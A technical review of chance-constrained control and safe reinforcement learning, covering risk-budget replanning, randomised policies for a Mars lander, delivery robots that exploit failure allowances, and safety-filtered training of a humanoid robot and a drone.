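*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang et al., 2021) gives the example of a racing car with two sharp curves ahead. Taking either curve fast carries a 10% chance of a crash, taking it slowly carries none, and the limit for both curves together is 10%. The planner plans to take the first curve fast and the second slowly. If the car survives the first curve, the planner replans with a new 10% limit and takes the second curve fast too. The total chance of a crash is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. In general, a planner that looks N steps ahead and renews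 its limit each time it replans can exceed the intended risk by a factor of N.

Renewing the limit does not always cause harm. In a simulated encounter at a T-junction with a 1% limit, a renewing planner crashed in only 0.1% of 1,000 runs, because there was only one risky moment and the planner's predictions were cautious. Huang and colleagues remove the danger with a planner that subtracts the risk of each action from a running budget and always keeps enough in reserve for an emergency stop. This planner crashed in 1.0% of runs, exactly the limit, and had a slightly lower navigation cost than the renewing planner.

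### Keeping account of the whole mission

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, show how to compute an optimal plan under a single limit on the probability of failure over the whole mission. Dynamic programming normally works backwards from the last step, finding the best action in each state given the best actions later. It can treat each state separately, but a mission-wide limit makes the choices in different states depend on each other.

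Suppose a lander has a 90% chance of arriving over smooth ground and a 10% chance of arriving over rough ground. If the limit on mission failure is 1%, the plan can allow a 10% chance of failure over rough ground, provided there is no chance of failure over smooth ground. Whether that 10% is acceptable depends on how likely the lander was to arrive over rough ground and on the risk planned for smooth ground, so it can't be judged from the rough-ground case alone.

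Wang and Gros therefore add a function Fₖ(s) to the state. It gives the probability that the system has been safe so far and is now in state s (for continuous states, a probability density). The policy and the system's dynamics determine each Fₖ₊₁ from Fₖ. At the last step, the sum of F over all safe states is the probability that the whole mission succeeds, and a plan gets an infinite cost if this probability is below 1 − δ. No step receives a new allowance for failure, because F tracks safety from the start of the mission. The drawback is that the planner must handle a whole function as part of the state. The paper sets out only a two-step example and offers the method as a basis for approximations.

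A planner can use ordinary dynamic programming if it replaces the limit with a penalty proportional to the failure probability. The landing planner does this by putting a Lagrange multiplier λ on the expected number of violations and adjusting λ until the plan meets the limit. With a 0.1% limit, the adjustment took about 16 rounds and three minutes on average. Sometimes, however, a tiny change in λ makes the planner switch between two very different plans, one well within the limit and one well over it.

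### Flipping a coin between two routes

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) shows that choosing between such plans at random can lower the expected cost. In its example, a driver chooses between two routes and must keep the probability of failure to at most 1%.

| Choice | Expected cost | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 20 | 0.5% |
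| Route B | 10 | 1.5% |
| Fair coin between A and B | 15 | 1.0% |

Without a coin flip, the driver must take route A, because route B exceeds the limit. Flipping the coin meets the limit exactly and saves 5.

This saving equals the duality gap. Suppose we add λ to a route's cost for each percentage point of risk above the limit and subtract λ for each point below it. Route A then costs 20 − 0.5λ and route B costs 10 + 0.5λ. For any λ ≥ 0, the lower of these adjusted costs is a lower bound on the cost of any choice that meets the limit. The bound is highest at λ = 10, where both routes cost 15. The best single route within the limit costs 20, so the gap is 5. Allowing a coin flip leaves the bound unchanged, because the adjusted cost of a mixture is an average of the two routes' adjusted costs and can't be lower than both. The fair coin has an expected cost of 15, equal to the bound, so it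 saves the full 5. Ono and colleagues prove that the saving equals the gap in general, under a mild technical condition.

With one limit, the best mixture never needs more than two plans. Each plan can be plotted as a point, with failure probability on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. Random mixtures of two plans lie on the straight line between their points, and mixtures of all the plans fill out a shape. The lowest-cost mixture that meets the limit lies on the lower edge of this shape, which is made of straight lines between pairs of plans. Each additional limit adds an axis and can require one more plan, so K limits need at most K + 1. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a flight with one limit for missing its destinations and another for entering a storm or no-fly zone, so the best mixture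 might contain three plans.

The same reasoning applies to cost budgets. If the routes caused 0.5 and 1.5 scratches on average and the budget were 1 scratch, the same coin flip would be optimal. The proofs cover a limit on any expected value, including a failure probability. Random policies therefore result from limiting an average, whichever of the two targets the designer chooses.

How much randomising helps depends on the problem. On one map with a 2% limit on failure, it cut the expected path length from 130.8 to 104.2. On 200 maps with randomly placed obstacles, it helped in only 37, often by very little.

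### Where the lander goes

The 2014 planner chose these landing sites among nine science targets labelled A to I:

| Failure limit | Landing site | Expected drive | Failure probability | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | near D | 637.81 m | 0.990% | 725 m |
| 0.1% | near E | 644.82 m | 0.016% | 801 m |
| 0.01% | near E | 645.54 m | 0.0094% | 911 m |

Landing near D shortens the drive, but D has more obstacles around it. Making the limit a hundred times stricter adds less than 8 metres to the expected drive. With the 0.1% limit, the plan uses less than a sixth of the risk it is allowed, because every plan with a shorter expected drive breaks the limit.

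The 2016 paper fills this gap with a weighted coin. The lander follows the safer plan with a probability of 84.9% and a riskier one with a probability of 15.1%. Their failure probabilities are 0.016% and 0.574%, which average to the limit of 0.1%. The expected drives are 645.49 and 641.02 metres, which average to 644.82. (The 2014 paper gives this same figure for the 0.1% limit, so it seems to have reported the lower bound rather than the cost of the safer plan.)

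Flipping the coin therefore saves 67 centimetres of driving but makes a crash six times as likely. This is worthwhile only to a planner who would give up a lander to save about 800 metres of driving, and λ measures this exchange rate. A failure limit puts no penalty on risk below it, so an optimiser will use up the remaining allowance for any gain, however small.

These probabilities also assume that the steering errors are Gaussian and of known size. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a rocket landing and an Earth–Mars transfer with any errors they can simulate. They check each limit by looking at the worst few per cent of simulated runs, so their guarantees are empirical and depend on the simulator's accuracy.

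### After the coin has landed

If the coin selects the riskier plan, the lander has a failure probability of 0.574%, almost six times the limit. Ono and colleagues concede that the plan may break the limit for anyone who has seen the result of the coin toss. They argue that if the result stays hidden, like the fate of Schrödinger's cat in its box, the failure probability is still within the limit. They also suggest imagining 1,000 landers, of which 999 have to land safely. The best strategy is then to send 849 to one site and 151 to the other.

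Hiding the coin is a weak defence because it does not change the lander's chances. A better defence starts from Wang and Gros's (2021) observation that a plan meeting the limit at the start can still lead to a state from which the chance of success is below the required level. For example, wind can push a lander towards rocks even if its plan met the limit. The limit averages over everything that might happen after the start, including the coin toss. But unlike the wind, the coin can be overruled by the planners. If it selects the riskier plan, they can still choose the safer one, which requires an extra 4.47 metres of driving.

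The calculation also holds only if the controller follows the first flip. If it checks the selected plan against the limit, it will always reject the riskier one, and the saving disappears. It will always end with the riskier plan if it flips again whenever the safer one comes up.

### Many copies

The example of 1,000 landers applies directly to a system that runs in many copies. The expected number of losses is about 0.14 at the first site and 0.87 at the second, or 1 in total. On average, then, 999 landers land safely, but if the landings fail independently, there is a 26% chance of losing two or more. A lander sent to the second site is also 36 times as likely to crash as one sent to the first. This inequality would be hard to defend if the landers carried people.

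If the developer flips the coin once and installs the result in all 1,000 copies, instead of having each copy flip its own, the average is still one loss. But there is a 15% chance that every copy follows the riskier plan, and in that case the expected number of losses is almost six.

The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of copies. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, the operator has to divide the limit among the copies as well as the steps. A fleet limit of 1%, divided equally, allows each copy a 0.001% chance of failing.

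### Missions without an end

A landing ends at touchdown, which sets its horizon. A warehouse robot or a software agent that runs indefinitely has no such endpoint, so its failure probability means little until someone chooses a horizon. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe for two systems, with risks of 0.01 and 0.001 at each step.

| Horizon in steps | Risk of 0.01 per step | Risk of 0.001 per step |
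|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

Over 10,000 steps both systems are nearly certain to fail, although the first lasts 100 steps on average and the second lasts 1,000. If expected cost counts catastrophes and the first catastrophe ends the run, it equals the failure probability, so it does not distinguish the systems either. A shorter horizon would distinguish them, as would a limit on the risk per step or on the mean time to failure.

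Huang and colleagues propose a limit that grows with the number of steps, T. The limit is ρ₀ + δT, where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ is here an additional allowance for each step. A designer can set δ to zero for a single task, or set ρ₀ to zero and limit the risk per million steps for a system that never stops. Small allowances add up. In one of their simulations, a truck has a collision limit of one in a million for a 25-second manoeuvre. They equate this to about one expected collision per year of operation, similar to the record of human drivers in trailer yards. In a demonstration with a real truck and virtual obstacles, δ was one in a million and the truck replanned 20 times a second. If each replanning counts as a step, the limit rises by 7.2 percentage points an hour and passes 100% after about 14 hours.

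An operator can also make a failure limit look stricter than it is by choosing a short horizon. If the operator splits 10,000 steps of service into 100 missions, each with its own 1% limit, the chance of at least one failure can again reach 63%.

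## A delivery robot that gives up on purpose under a limit on failure probability

The Mars planner used its spare allowance for failure to shorten the rover's drive by 67 centimetres. An optimal controller can also use the allowance to fail on purpose when a failed run uses less energy than a successful one. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show this in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* with a simulated delivery robot that has to reach its target in at least 60% of runs while using as little energy as possible. In some runs the robot stays near its starting point and never makes the delivery, and in the others it takes a long, cautious route.

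### The task

The robot moves in a 10 × 10 square for 15 steps. At each step the controller chooses a speed between 0 and 3 and a heading, and random disturbances shift the heading and the position. The energy used in a run is the sum of the chosen speeds, so a robot that stands still uses none.

Schmid and colleagues call a run safe only if the robot reaches the target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle. A robot that never leaves its starting point therefore counts as unsafe even though it damages nothing, so "failed" is a better word than "unsafe" for runs that don't meet this definition.

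The standard joint chance constraint minimises the average energy over all runs, including failed ones, while keeping the success probability at 0.6 or more. A simplified example shows why this produces both the idle robots and the long detours. Suppose a short route past the obstacles uses 12 units of energy and succeeds in 60% of attempts, while a long route uses 17 and succeeds in 95%. Always taking the short route meets the requirement and uses 12 units on average. Taking the long route in about 63% of runs and staying put in the rest also meets it, but uses 10.7 on average. This is because staying put uses no energy and the long route uses less energy per delivery once failed attempts are included (17.9 units against 20). Customers get 60% of their parcels either way, but each successful run uses 17 units instead of 12.

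On one map, Schmid and colleagues found that the average cost of all runs rose linearly with the success probability, while the average cost of successful runs stayed the same. Lowering the required success probability only made the robot stay at the start more often.

### Three states and two actions

A smaller example has a start state, a failure state, a success state and a single decision. One action has a cost of 0 and always leads to failure. The other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success probability is 25%.

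If the controller tries with probability q, it succeeds with probability q/2 and has an expected cost of q. A success probability of 25% requires q to be at least 0.5, and any higher value raises the expected cost.

| Policy | Expected cost | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0 | 0 |
| Try half the time | 0.5 | 25% |
| Always try | 1 | 50% |

Under the standard formulation, the optimal controller therefore tries in half of all runs and fails on purpose in the other half. It also fails in a quarter of all runs despite trying. Always trying would double the success probability to 50%, but this formulation does not reward any increase above 25%.

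Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues called such behaviour "hedonistic" in an earlier paper, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024). They required a similar robot to reach a target with a probability of 60%. The policy that minimized energy use used none and reached the target in only 0.32% of runs. The optimal solution chose at random between a policy that succeeded 64% of the time and one that succeeded 52% of the time, in proportions that gave exactly 60%. But the planner had approximated the robot's motion on a coarse grid. In simulations without this approximation, the success rate was only 56%, because a policy that aims for exactly the required probability has no margin for errors in the model.

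The same experiments show why designers want to allow some chance of failure. In a task where the robot only had to stay out of a forbidden area, the safest policy succeeded in 94.7% of runs and used 11.87 units of energy. Accepting a 90% success rate cut the energy to 3.63 units.

### Counting only the cost of successful runs

The 2026 paper proposes what it calls the safe-optimal formulation. It gives every trajectory h a weight a(h) between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights together with the policy:

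minimise E[a(h) × C(h)]

subject to E[a(h) × S(h)] ≥ α

C(h) is the trajectory's total energy cost, S(h) is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and α is the required success probability. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard formulation.

To see which weights are best, combine the two lines with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Apart from a constant, each trajectory then contributes

a(h) × (C(h) − λ × S(h)).

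A failed trajectory has S = 0, so it contributes a × C, which is smallest when the weight is 0. A successful one contributes a × (C − λ), so its best weight is 1 if it cost less than λ and 0 if it cost more. (One step of the paper's derivation puts this cut-off at λ(1 − α), but the objective that its algorithm optimises gives λ.)

For a fixed λ, both formulations resemble a courier's contract. Under the standard formulation, the courier earns λ for each delivery and pays for the energy used in every run. Under the safe-optimal formulation, the courier earns the difference when a delivery costs less than λ, and otherwise earns and pays nothing. Staying at the start no longer saves money, so any attempt with some chance of a delivery below λ is worth making. In the two-route example, the safe-optimal objective is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 for the short route and 0.6 × 17 = 10.2 for the long one, so the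 robot always takes the short route.

When the requirement is met exactly, the formulation in effect minimises the average cost of the lowest-cost 60% of runs, with failed runs assigned infinite cost. CVaR instead averages the highest-cost runs. The safe-optimal formulation gives no protection against occasional very high-cost deliveries. Schmid and colleagues leave the connection with CVaR to future work.

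### Why the state includes the energy used so far

At step 3 the run could still succeed or fail, and the outcome determines whether the energy being used will count. The controller has to keep a running total until the run ends, so Schmid and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state, along with a record of whether the run has failed. They prove that the result is an ordinary CMDP whose optimal policies also solve the original problem.

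The running total also changes which action is best. Suppose λ is 20, and the robot can take either a shortcut that uses another 2 units and succeeds half the time, or a detour that uses another 6 and succeeds 90% of the time.

| Energy used so far | Expected value of shortcut | Expected value of detour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 × (20 − 6) = 7 | 0.9 × (20 − 10) = 9 |
| 12 | 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 3 | 0.9 × (20 − 18) = 1.8 |

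A robot that has used 4 units should take the detour, and one that has used 12 should take the shortcut. Under the standard formulation, the detour is better in both cases because the energy already used counts regardless of what happens next.

This extra state variable makes the computation larger. Schmid and colleagues divided the square into 50 × 50 cells and the accumulated cost into 225 levels, which gives 562,500 combinations. Solving the problem for one value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds.

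### Why not ignore every failed run?

A simpler remedy would fix the weights in advance, at 1 for every successful run and 0 for every failed one. This would reward the controller for making runs fail when they use a lot of energy. Suppose 80% of runs would succeed, but a quarter of those hit strong disturbances and use 30 units of energy each. In those runs, the controller could steer the robot into an obstacle just before the target. The success probability would fall to 60%, which still meets the requirement, and the objective would fall by 0.2 × 30 = 6.

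When the weights can be chosen freely, high-cost runs can have a weight of 0 whether they succeed or fail, so crashing the robot in those runs neither improves nor worsens the objective. Several policies with different success probabilities can therefore be equally good under this formulation.

The three-state example has such a tie. The objective is 0.25 whether the controller tries half the time, with full weight on every success, or always tries, with a weight of one half on every success. The safe-optimal formulation thus allows the controller to try every time but does not require it to.

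Schmid and colleagues suggest a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies, but it maximises the weighted success probability, which is 25% for both policies here, so it does not break this tie. Maximising the unweighted probability would break it. The problem may be rare in practice, since they found no measurable ambiguity in tasks with more than a few steps. With random disturbances, even a badly placed robot usually has some chance of succeeding at low cost, so giving up is strictly worse than trying.

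### Results on four maps

Schmid and colleagues compared the formulations on four maps at a required success probability of 0.6. They used dynamic programming to compute one policy for each formulation and reinforcement learning to train a second policy for the safe-optimal formulation. The table gives the average energy cost over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Map | Runs | Standard | Safe-optimal | Safe-optimal, learned |
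|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | All | 9.84 | 12.53 | 12.49 |
| | Failed | 0.96 | 6.85 | 7.77 |
| | Successful | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a slit | All | 9.46 | 11.39 | 14.62 |
| | Failed | 0.68 | 6.75 | 11.67 |
| | Successful | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | All | 8.47 | 10.16 | 12.15 |
| | Failed | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.26 |
| | Successful | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | All | 5.85 | 5.93 | 7.93 |
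| | Failed | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.28 |
| | Successful | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

The deliberate failures show up in the standard column, where failed runs accumulated less than 1 unit of cost on every map because the robots hardly moved. Under the safe-optimal formulation, failed runs accumulated between 4 and 7 units because the robots set out and failed on the way.

The remedy's effect depends on the map. With dynamic programming, it reduced the average accumulated cost of successful runs by 24% on the Balls map, 12% on the map with a slit, 5% on Zigzag and only 1% on Simple. The average over all runs rose by 1% on Balls and by 20 to 27% on the other three. An owner who pays for the energy of every robot, including those that fail, might reasonably prefer the standard policy on the Simple map.

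The slit is a narrow gap that shortens the route but brings the robot close to the unsafe area. As λ rose from 14 to 20, the safe-optimal robot switched from the slit to the way round. Its success probability rose from 46% to 96%, and the average cost of a successful run rose from 12.4 to 17.0. Here a designer can accept more risk to lower the average cost of a successful delivery, a trade-off that was not available under the standard formulation.

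The learned policies did not give up either, but they lost most of the reduction in cost. On three of the four maps, their successful runs had a slightly higher cost than those of the standard policy, and on the map with a slit, the robot never learned to go through it. The robot receives its reward only at the end of a run, which makes learning slow, so Schmid and colleagues first trained it to succeed as often as possible, starting from random positions, and later lowered λ until the success rate was about 60%. They suspect that beginning with such a cautious policy kept the robot on cautious routes. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes per map.

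### A parked robot and a crashed one

Schmid and colleagues describe the remaining failures under their formulation as "collateral damage" from risky manoeuvres near obstacles. For anyone standing near the robot, these failures are worse than those of the standard policy. Many of the robots that fail under the standard policy stay parked at the start, whereas the safe-optimal policy sends them past obstacles, and some collide. The two policies have about the same failure probability only because a missed delivery and a collision count equally as failures.

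A designer can avoid this by treating missed deliveries and collisions separately. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) maximises the probability of reaching the target while keeping the probability of entering a hazard below a limit. A robot with this objective gains nothing by staying at the start if it can travel safely, and it cannot exceed the collision limit by missing fewer deliveries. The paper also shows that the best policy may have to depend on time or on past events. In one of its examples, every policy that depends only on the current state has an arrival probability almost 1 below the best policy's.

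### What causes the deliberate failures

The robot gives up because failed runs carry only a small penalty in the objective and the limit allows 40% of runs to fail. Neither condition depends on using failure probability as the constraint. As with the chemical tank, an expected-cost budget of 0.4, with a cost of 1 for each failed run, allows exactly the same policies, so the robot gives up just as often.

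*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports a similar split under a constraint on discounted expected cost. An agent on a 25 × 25 grid has to reach the opposite corner while rarely entering any of 45 obstacle cells. With strict limits on both path length and collisions, the computed policy seems to choose at random between a route to the goal that is not safe enough and wandering in an obstacle-free area. This is weaker evidence because no policy could meet both limits, and the algorithm returned the nearest compromise.

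Another remedy is to include the harm of failure in the objective. In the three-state example, let each failure cost M. Never trying costs M, and always trying costs 1 + M/2. When M is more than 2, the controller therefore tries every time and succeeds in 50% of runs, and the 25% requirement no longer affects its choice. This would work for deliveries, since a lost parcel has a price. It is less suitable when failure means a death, because Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to mixing an explosion's cost with a plant's yield also applies.

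A learned agent may not use its allowance for failure even when the optimal policy would. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also minimises the cost of all runs under a minimum success probability. When the minimum was 50%, the agents succeeded in 78% to 94% of runs on four simulated tasks. If an update that lowers the cost would also make success less likely, the algorithm removes the conflicting part, which typically keeps the success probability above the minimum. When the minimum was 0, a simulated hopping robot stayed almost still and rarely reached its target.

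Pan and colleagues also warn that an agent can stay near its starting point because it reaches the target too rarely during training to learn from it. Behaviour alone therefore does not show whether a trained robot that stands still is exploiting the limit or has not learned the task.

### Less care after the first violation

The delivery robot cannot leave an obstacle once it has entered one. In tasks where a run continues after a violation, a failure limit has a second effect. Once a violation has happened, even by accident, the controller has no further reason to be careful, as with the tank controller after an overflow. An additive cost still gives it a reason to avoid further violations.

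In 2023, Schmid and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of a vehicle that has to get close to a central point while avoiding a forbidden area. One policy was penalised once, at the first violation, and the other at every step in the forbidden area. They adjusted the penalties until both policies stayed out of the area in 90% of runs. When the vehicle did enter the area, it tended to leave as fast as possible under the repeated penalty, but kept crossing towards the centre under the single one. The single penalty gave a lower average cost, 7,260 against 7,580.

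The difference was much larger when the forbidden area covered the central point, where the cost is lowest. With a required success probability of 10%, the policy with the single penalty had a cost of 1,522, compared with 3,330 for the policy with the repeated penalty.

In another of their simulations, an additive cost also leads to deliberate damage. A fishery has to catch as much as possible in 100 time steps, with at least a 75% chance of keeping the stock above 13 units throughout. Below that level the fish almost never recover. With a single penalty, the controller fishes harder early on, and when a collapse looks likely it tries to catch whatever is left. A repeated penalty recurs at every step after a collapse, so the total is much larger for an early collapse than for one at the end. That controller protects the stock for most of the period and then crashes it on purpose. The single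 penalty gave a catch of 130.13 units and the repeated one 121.69, both with a 75% chance of meeting the limit.

Neither penalty includes the value of the fish stock after step 100. A longer horizon, or a value for the fish left at the end, would make the final crash less attractive.

### Reversible violations and crashes

Schmid and colleagues argue that the standard formulation suits violations that can be undone. Their example is an office that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23 °C. This seriously harms nobody, and the energy saved is a real benefit. But an airline gains nothing from the fuel a plane didn't burn because it crashed, so Schmid and colleagues would leave the cost of such flights out of the objective.

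They are right about which energy costs should count, but the standard formulation doesn't become suitable just because a violation can be reversed. If the office becomes too warm at ten in the morning, a limit on the probability of any violation gives the controller no reason to cool it for the rest of the day. People in the office would be better off with a cost for every hour it is too warm.

In the 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the standard formulation fits systems that return to their initial state after each run, repeat the task many times, and have constraints that no longer matter once broken. A refrigerated shipment of vaccine could meet these conditions if getting too warm once makes the vaccine worthless, because cooling it further would only waste electricity. The objective would still need to include the price of the vaccine, or the controller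 might save electricity by deliberately spoiling as many shipments as the limit allows.

The safe-optimal formulation removes the reward for crashing early to save fuel. This matters more when the allowance is larger. If an airline accepted one crash in ten million flights, deliberate crashes could save only about a ten-millionth of its fuel bill, whereas the delivery robot could skip up to 40% of its trips. But under both formulations, a planner will still use up the allowance for crashes if this makes the other flights cheaper, as the Mars planner does.

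## A humanoid robot and a drone: learning and checking a small failure probability

The delivery robot's planner had a model of how the robot moves, so it could calculate the failure probability of any policy. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate this probability from its own episodes, which gets harder as failures become rarer. Mestres and colleagues at Caltech faced this problem in 2026 when they trained policies for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. Their theory covers limits on failure probability, but training directly on such a limit tended to stall, so they trained every robot on an additive cost instead.

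### A filter on each update

Let V be the amount by which a policy exceeds its safety limit, so that V ≤ 0 means the policy meets it. For a failure limit, V is the failure probability minus δ. Each update changes the policy's parameters by h × ξ, where h is the step size and ξ is a direction that must satisfy

αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0.

Here α and β are positive constants, and ∇V·ξ is the predicted rate of change of V. Among the directions that satisfy this condition, the algorithm picks the one closest to the gradient of the reward. If there are none, it moves in the direction that lowers V fastest.

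The first two terms control how quickly the policy can approach its limit. With the drone's settings (α = 0.1 and h = 0.15), the predicted effect of one update can use at most 1.5% of the remaining slack. If the policy is already over the limit, the update must remove at least 1.5% of the excess. The third term discourages long steps, for which a straight-line prediction is unreliable. If h is small enough, this term exceeds the prediction error, so an algorithm that knew V and its gradient exactly would never move from a safe policy to an unsafe one.

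In the experiments, PPO proposes each update. The algorithm keeps the proposal if it satisfies the condition and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one.

### What the guarantee promises

A real learner has to estimate V and its gradient from sampled episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts within its limit never exceeds it by more than

c = b + ε + (g + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

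In this formula, b is the bias in the estimate of V, g is the bias in the estimate of its gradient, ε is the sampling error, and L measures how quickly the true gradient changes. If the policy starts V₀ over the limit, its excess after t updates is at most (1 − αh)ᵗ × V₀ + c.

More episodes reduce ε but not b or g. If the estimated failure probability can be 2 percentage points too low, the best guarantee a 10% limit can give is a failure probability of at most 12%. A designer who knew c could tighten the limit by that amount, but Mestres and colleagues have no tight bounds on the biases in their experiments. The biases come from common shortcuts, such as using a neural network to predict future costs and taking several gradient steps on the same data.

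The bound is loose at the humanoid's settings. Since α is 0.00002 and β is 1, the formula multiplies the squared gradient error by at least 25,000. To keep that term below 0.01, the gradient error must be less than about 0.0006. The bound also guarantees only a very slow recovery from an unsafe start. Over the roughly 6,000 updates it took to train the robot to squat, the bound on the initial excess shrinks by only 6%.

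The theorem also requires far more data than the experiments used. The number of episodes it requires per update grows with the number of parameters, and the squatting policy has over 160,000. If each component of the sampled gradient can be as large as 1 and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires more than 500 million episodes per update. Each update in the experiments used 4,096 segments of 24 steps. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions on episodes and step size, and that the robots were safer in practice than the guarantees imply.

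### The additive stand-in

Mestres and colleagues suggest that the failure limit stalled learning because its signal is sparse. Their replacement is a smoothed version of the strict budget from the navigating robot, which keeps the expected number of violations to at most δ. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/T, and each safe step earns a small credit:

cost of a safe step = (δ/T) × (e⁻ᵐ − 1),

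where m is 0 at the edge of the safe set and generally grows with distance from it. The constraint is that the average total must not exceed zero.

A humanoid episode lasts 10 seconds, or 500 steps, and its limit is 10%, so a safe step can earn a credit of up to 0.0002. One violation cancels the credit from ten completely safe episodes. Every safe step would earn the full credit without smoothing, but smoothing reduces the credit to zero at the edge. This makes the budget stricter and gives the agent a reason to keep its distance before any violation happens. For the drone, m depends on how close it will come to an obstacle in the next half second if neither changes velocity. This graded signal is weak, however, because the credits in an episode add up to at most δ.

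With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, the guarantee is about 30 times weaker, as in the earlier calculation. The humanoid's 10% limit therefore becomes an upper bound of 300%, which guarantees nothing. The drone's episodes have 1,000 steps, so its guarantee is about 2,300 times weaker. A discount factor of 0.9999 would have raised the humanoid's bound only from 10% to about 10.3%.

Discounting probably had a smaller effect in practice. The algorithm adds up costs over segments of at most 24 or 32 steps that can start anywhere in an episode, so even the last step of a 24-step segment keeps 79% of its weight. But the algorithm doesn't count violations against an action if they happen after the segment ends, which is at most half a second after the action for the squatting robot and a quarter of a second for the drone.

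### Results in simulation and on hardware

The table gives the safety requirements and the amount of simulated training.

| Task | Safe set | Limit δ | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 20°, pitch within 29°, centre of pressure within the area of support | 10% | 520 million |
| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 10% | 590 million |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | 790 million |
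| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% | 790 million |

The drone had to hover at a target that moved every 5 seconds while some of the obstacles flew towards it. Mestres and colleagues repeated each training run five times and plotted the share of episodes with at least one violation, but they don't state the final rates. They therefore measured failure probability even though they trained on the additive cost.

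On all four tasks, the new method had fewer failed episodes than PPO without the constraint. Its rewards were similar to PPO's for walking and for the drone. On squatting, it was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a fixed penalty for violations did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight varied greatly between tasks. This supports Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to penalties, although one of the new method's own settings, α, was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid.

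The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The drone avoided obstacles that approached it and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues don't report how many flights it made, so the test shows that the policy can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

### One yes-or-no answer per episode

A failure limit gives the learner one bit per episode, whether it failed or not, and for most of training that bit is nearly always the same. A humanoid that hasn't learned to stand fails in almost every episode, so the outcome doesn't indicate which actions were better. This probably explains the stalling better than rare failures do, since limits of 5% and 10% still allow fairly frequent failures.

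The opposite problem appears once failures become rare. Each squatting update uses about as many steps as 200 full episodes. With a failure probability of 10%, an update would include about 20 failures. At 0.1%, about four in five updates would include none.

One remedy is to keep track of how much of the safety budget is left, as Sauté RL does. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* counts a run as failed if its total cost exceeds a budget. Let q(s, b, k) be the probability of failure from state s with budget b left and k steps to go. If the policy takes action a, which costs c, then

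q(s, b, k) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − c, k − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of the last two steps has a 10% chance of costing 1 unit. With one unit left, the run fails only if both steps incur the cost, which has a probability of 1%. With nothing left, the probability of failure is 19%.

The recursion lets a planner learn about failures from single steps. If a disaster requires two faults in a row, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the planner can estimate both probabilities from tens of thousands of samples and multiply them, even if no run has ever failed. The method also collects just one set of samples of each action's results in each state, and uses it to check every candidate policy against the worst transition probabilities that are plausible given those samples.

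The paper tests this on a battery in a simulated power grid. The probability that the total overload on the lines exceeds a threshold must be at most 15%. A cost budget can guarantee this by keeping the average total overload below 15% of the threshold, because a higher failure probability would push the average above that level. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the new method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The cost-budget method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and with a million its reward was still about 0.2% lower. The practical benefit here is that the new method needs much less data.

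This approach suits problems whose states a computer can list. A humanoid's joint positions and speeds vary continuously, so the table would be far too large. Even when the states can be listed, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Inferring which step was to blame

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use a neural network to identify which steps made a trajectory unsafe. The network learns from whole trajectories, each with a single label, safe or unsafe. It gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the product of the scores is the estimated probability that the trajectory is safe. A score of 0.2, for example, cuts this probability by 80%. Since no score can exceed 1, later steps can't raise the probability, so the method assumes that later actions can never make an unsafe trajectory safe again.

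Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which standard methods for cost budgets can handle. To make at least 90% of runs safe, Low and Kumar require the average sum of the logarithms to be at least log 0.9, or −0.105. This is stricter than the original target. For example, if the network gives 95 runs out of 100 a 99% chance of being safe and the other five a 1% chance, the average chance is 94%, which meets the target, but the average logarithm is −0.24, which is below −0.105. But Low and Kumar also discount the sum, so meeting their constraint no longer guarantees the 90% target.

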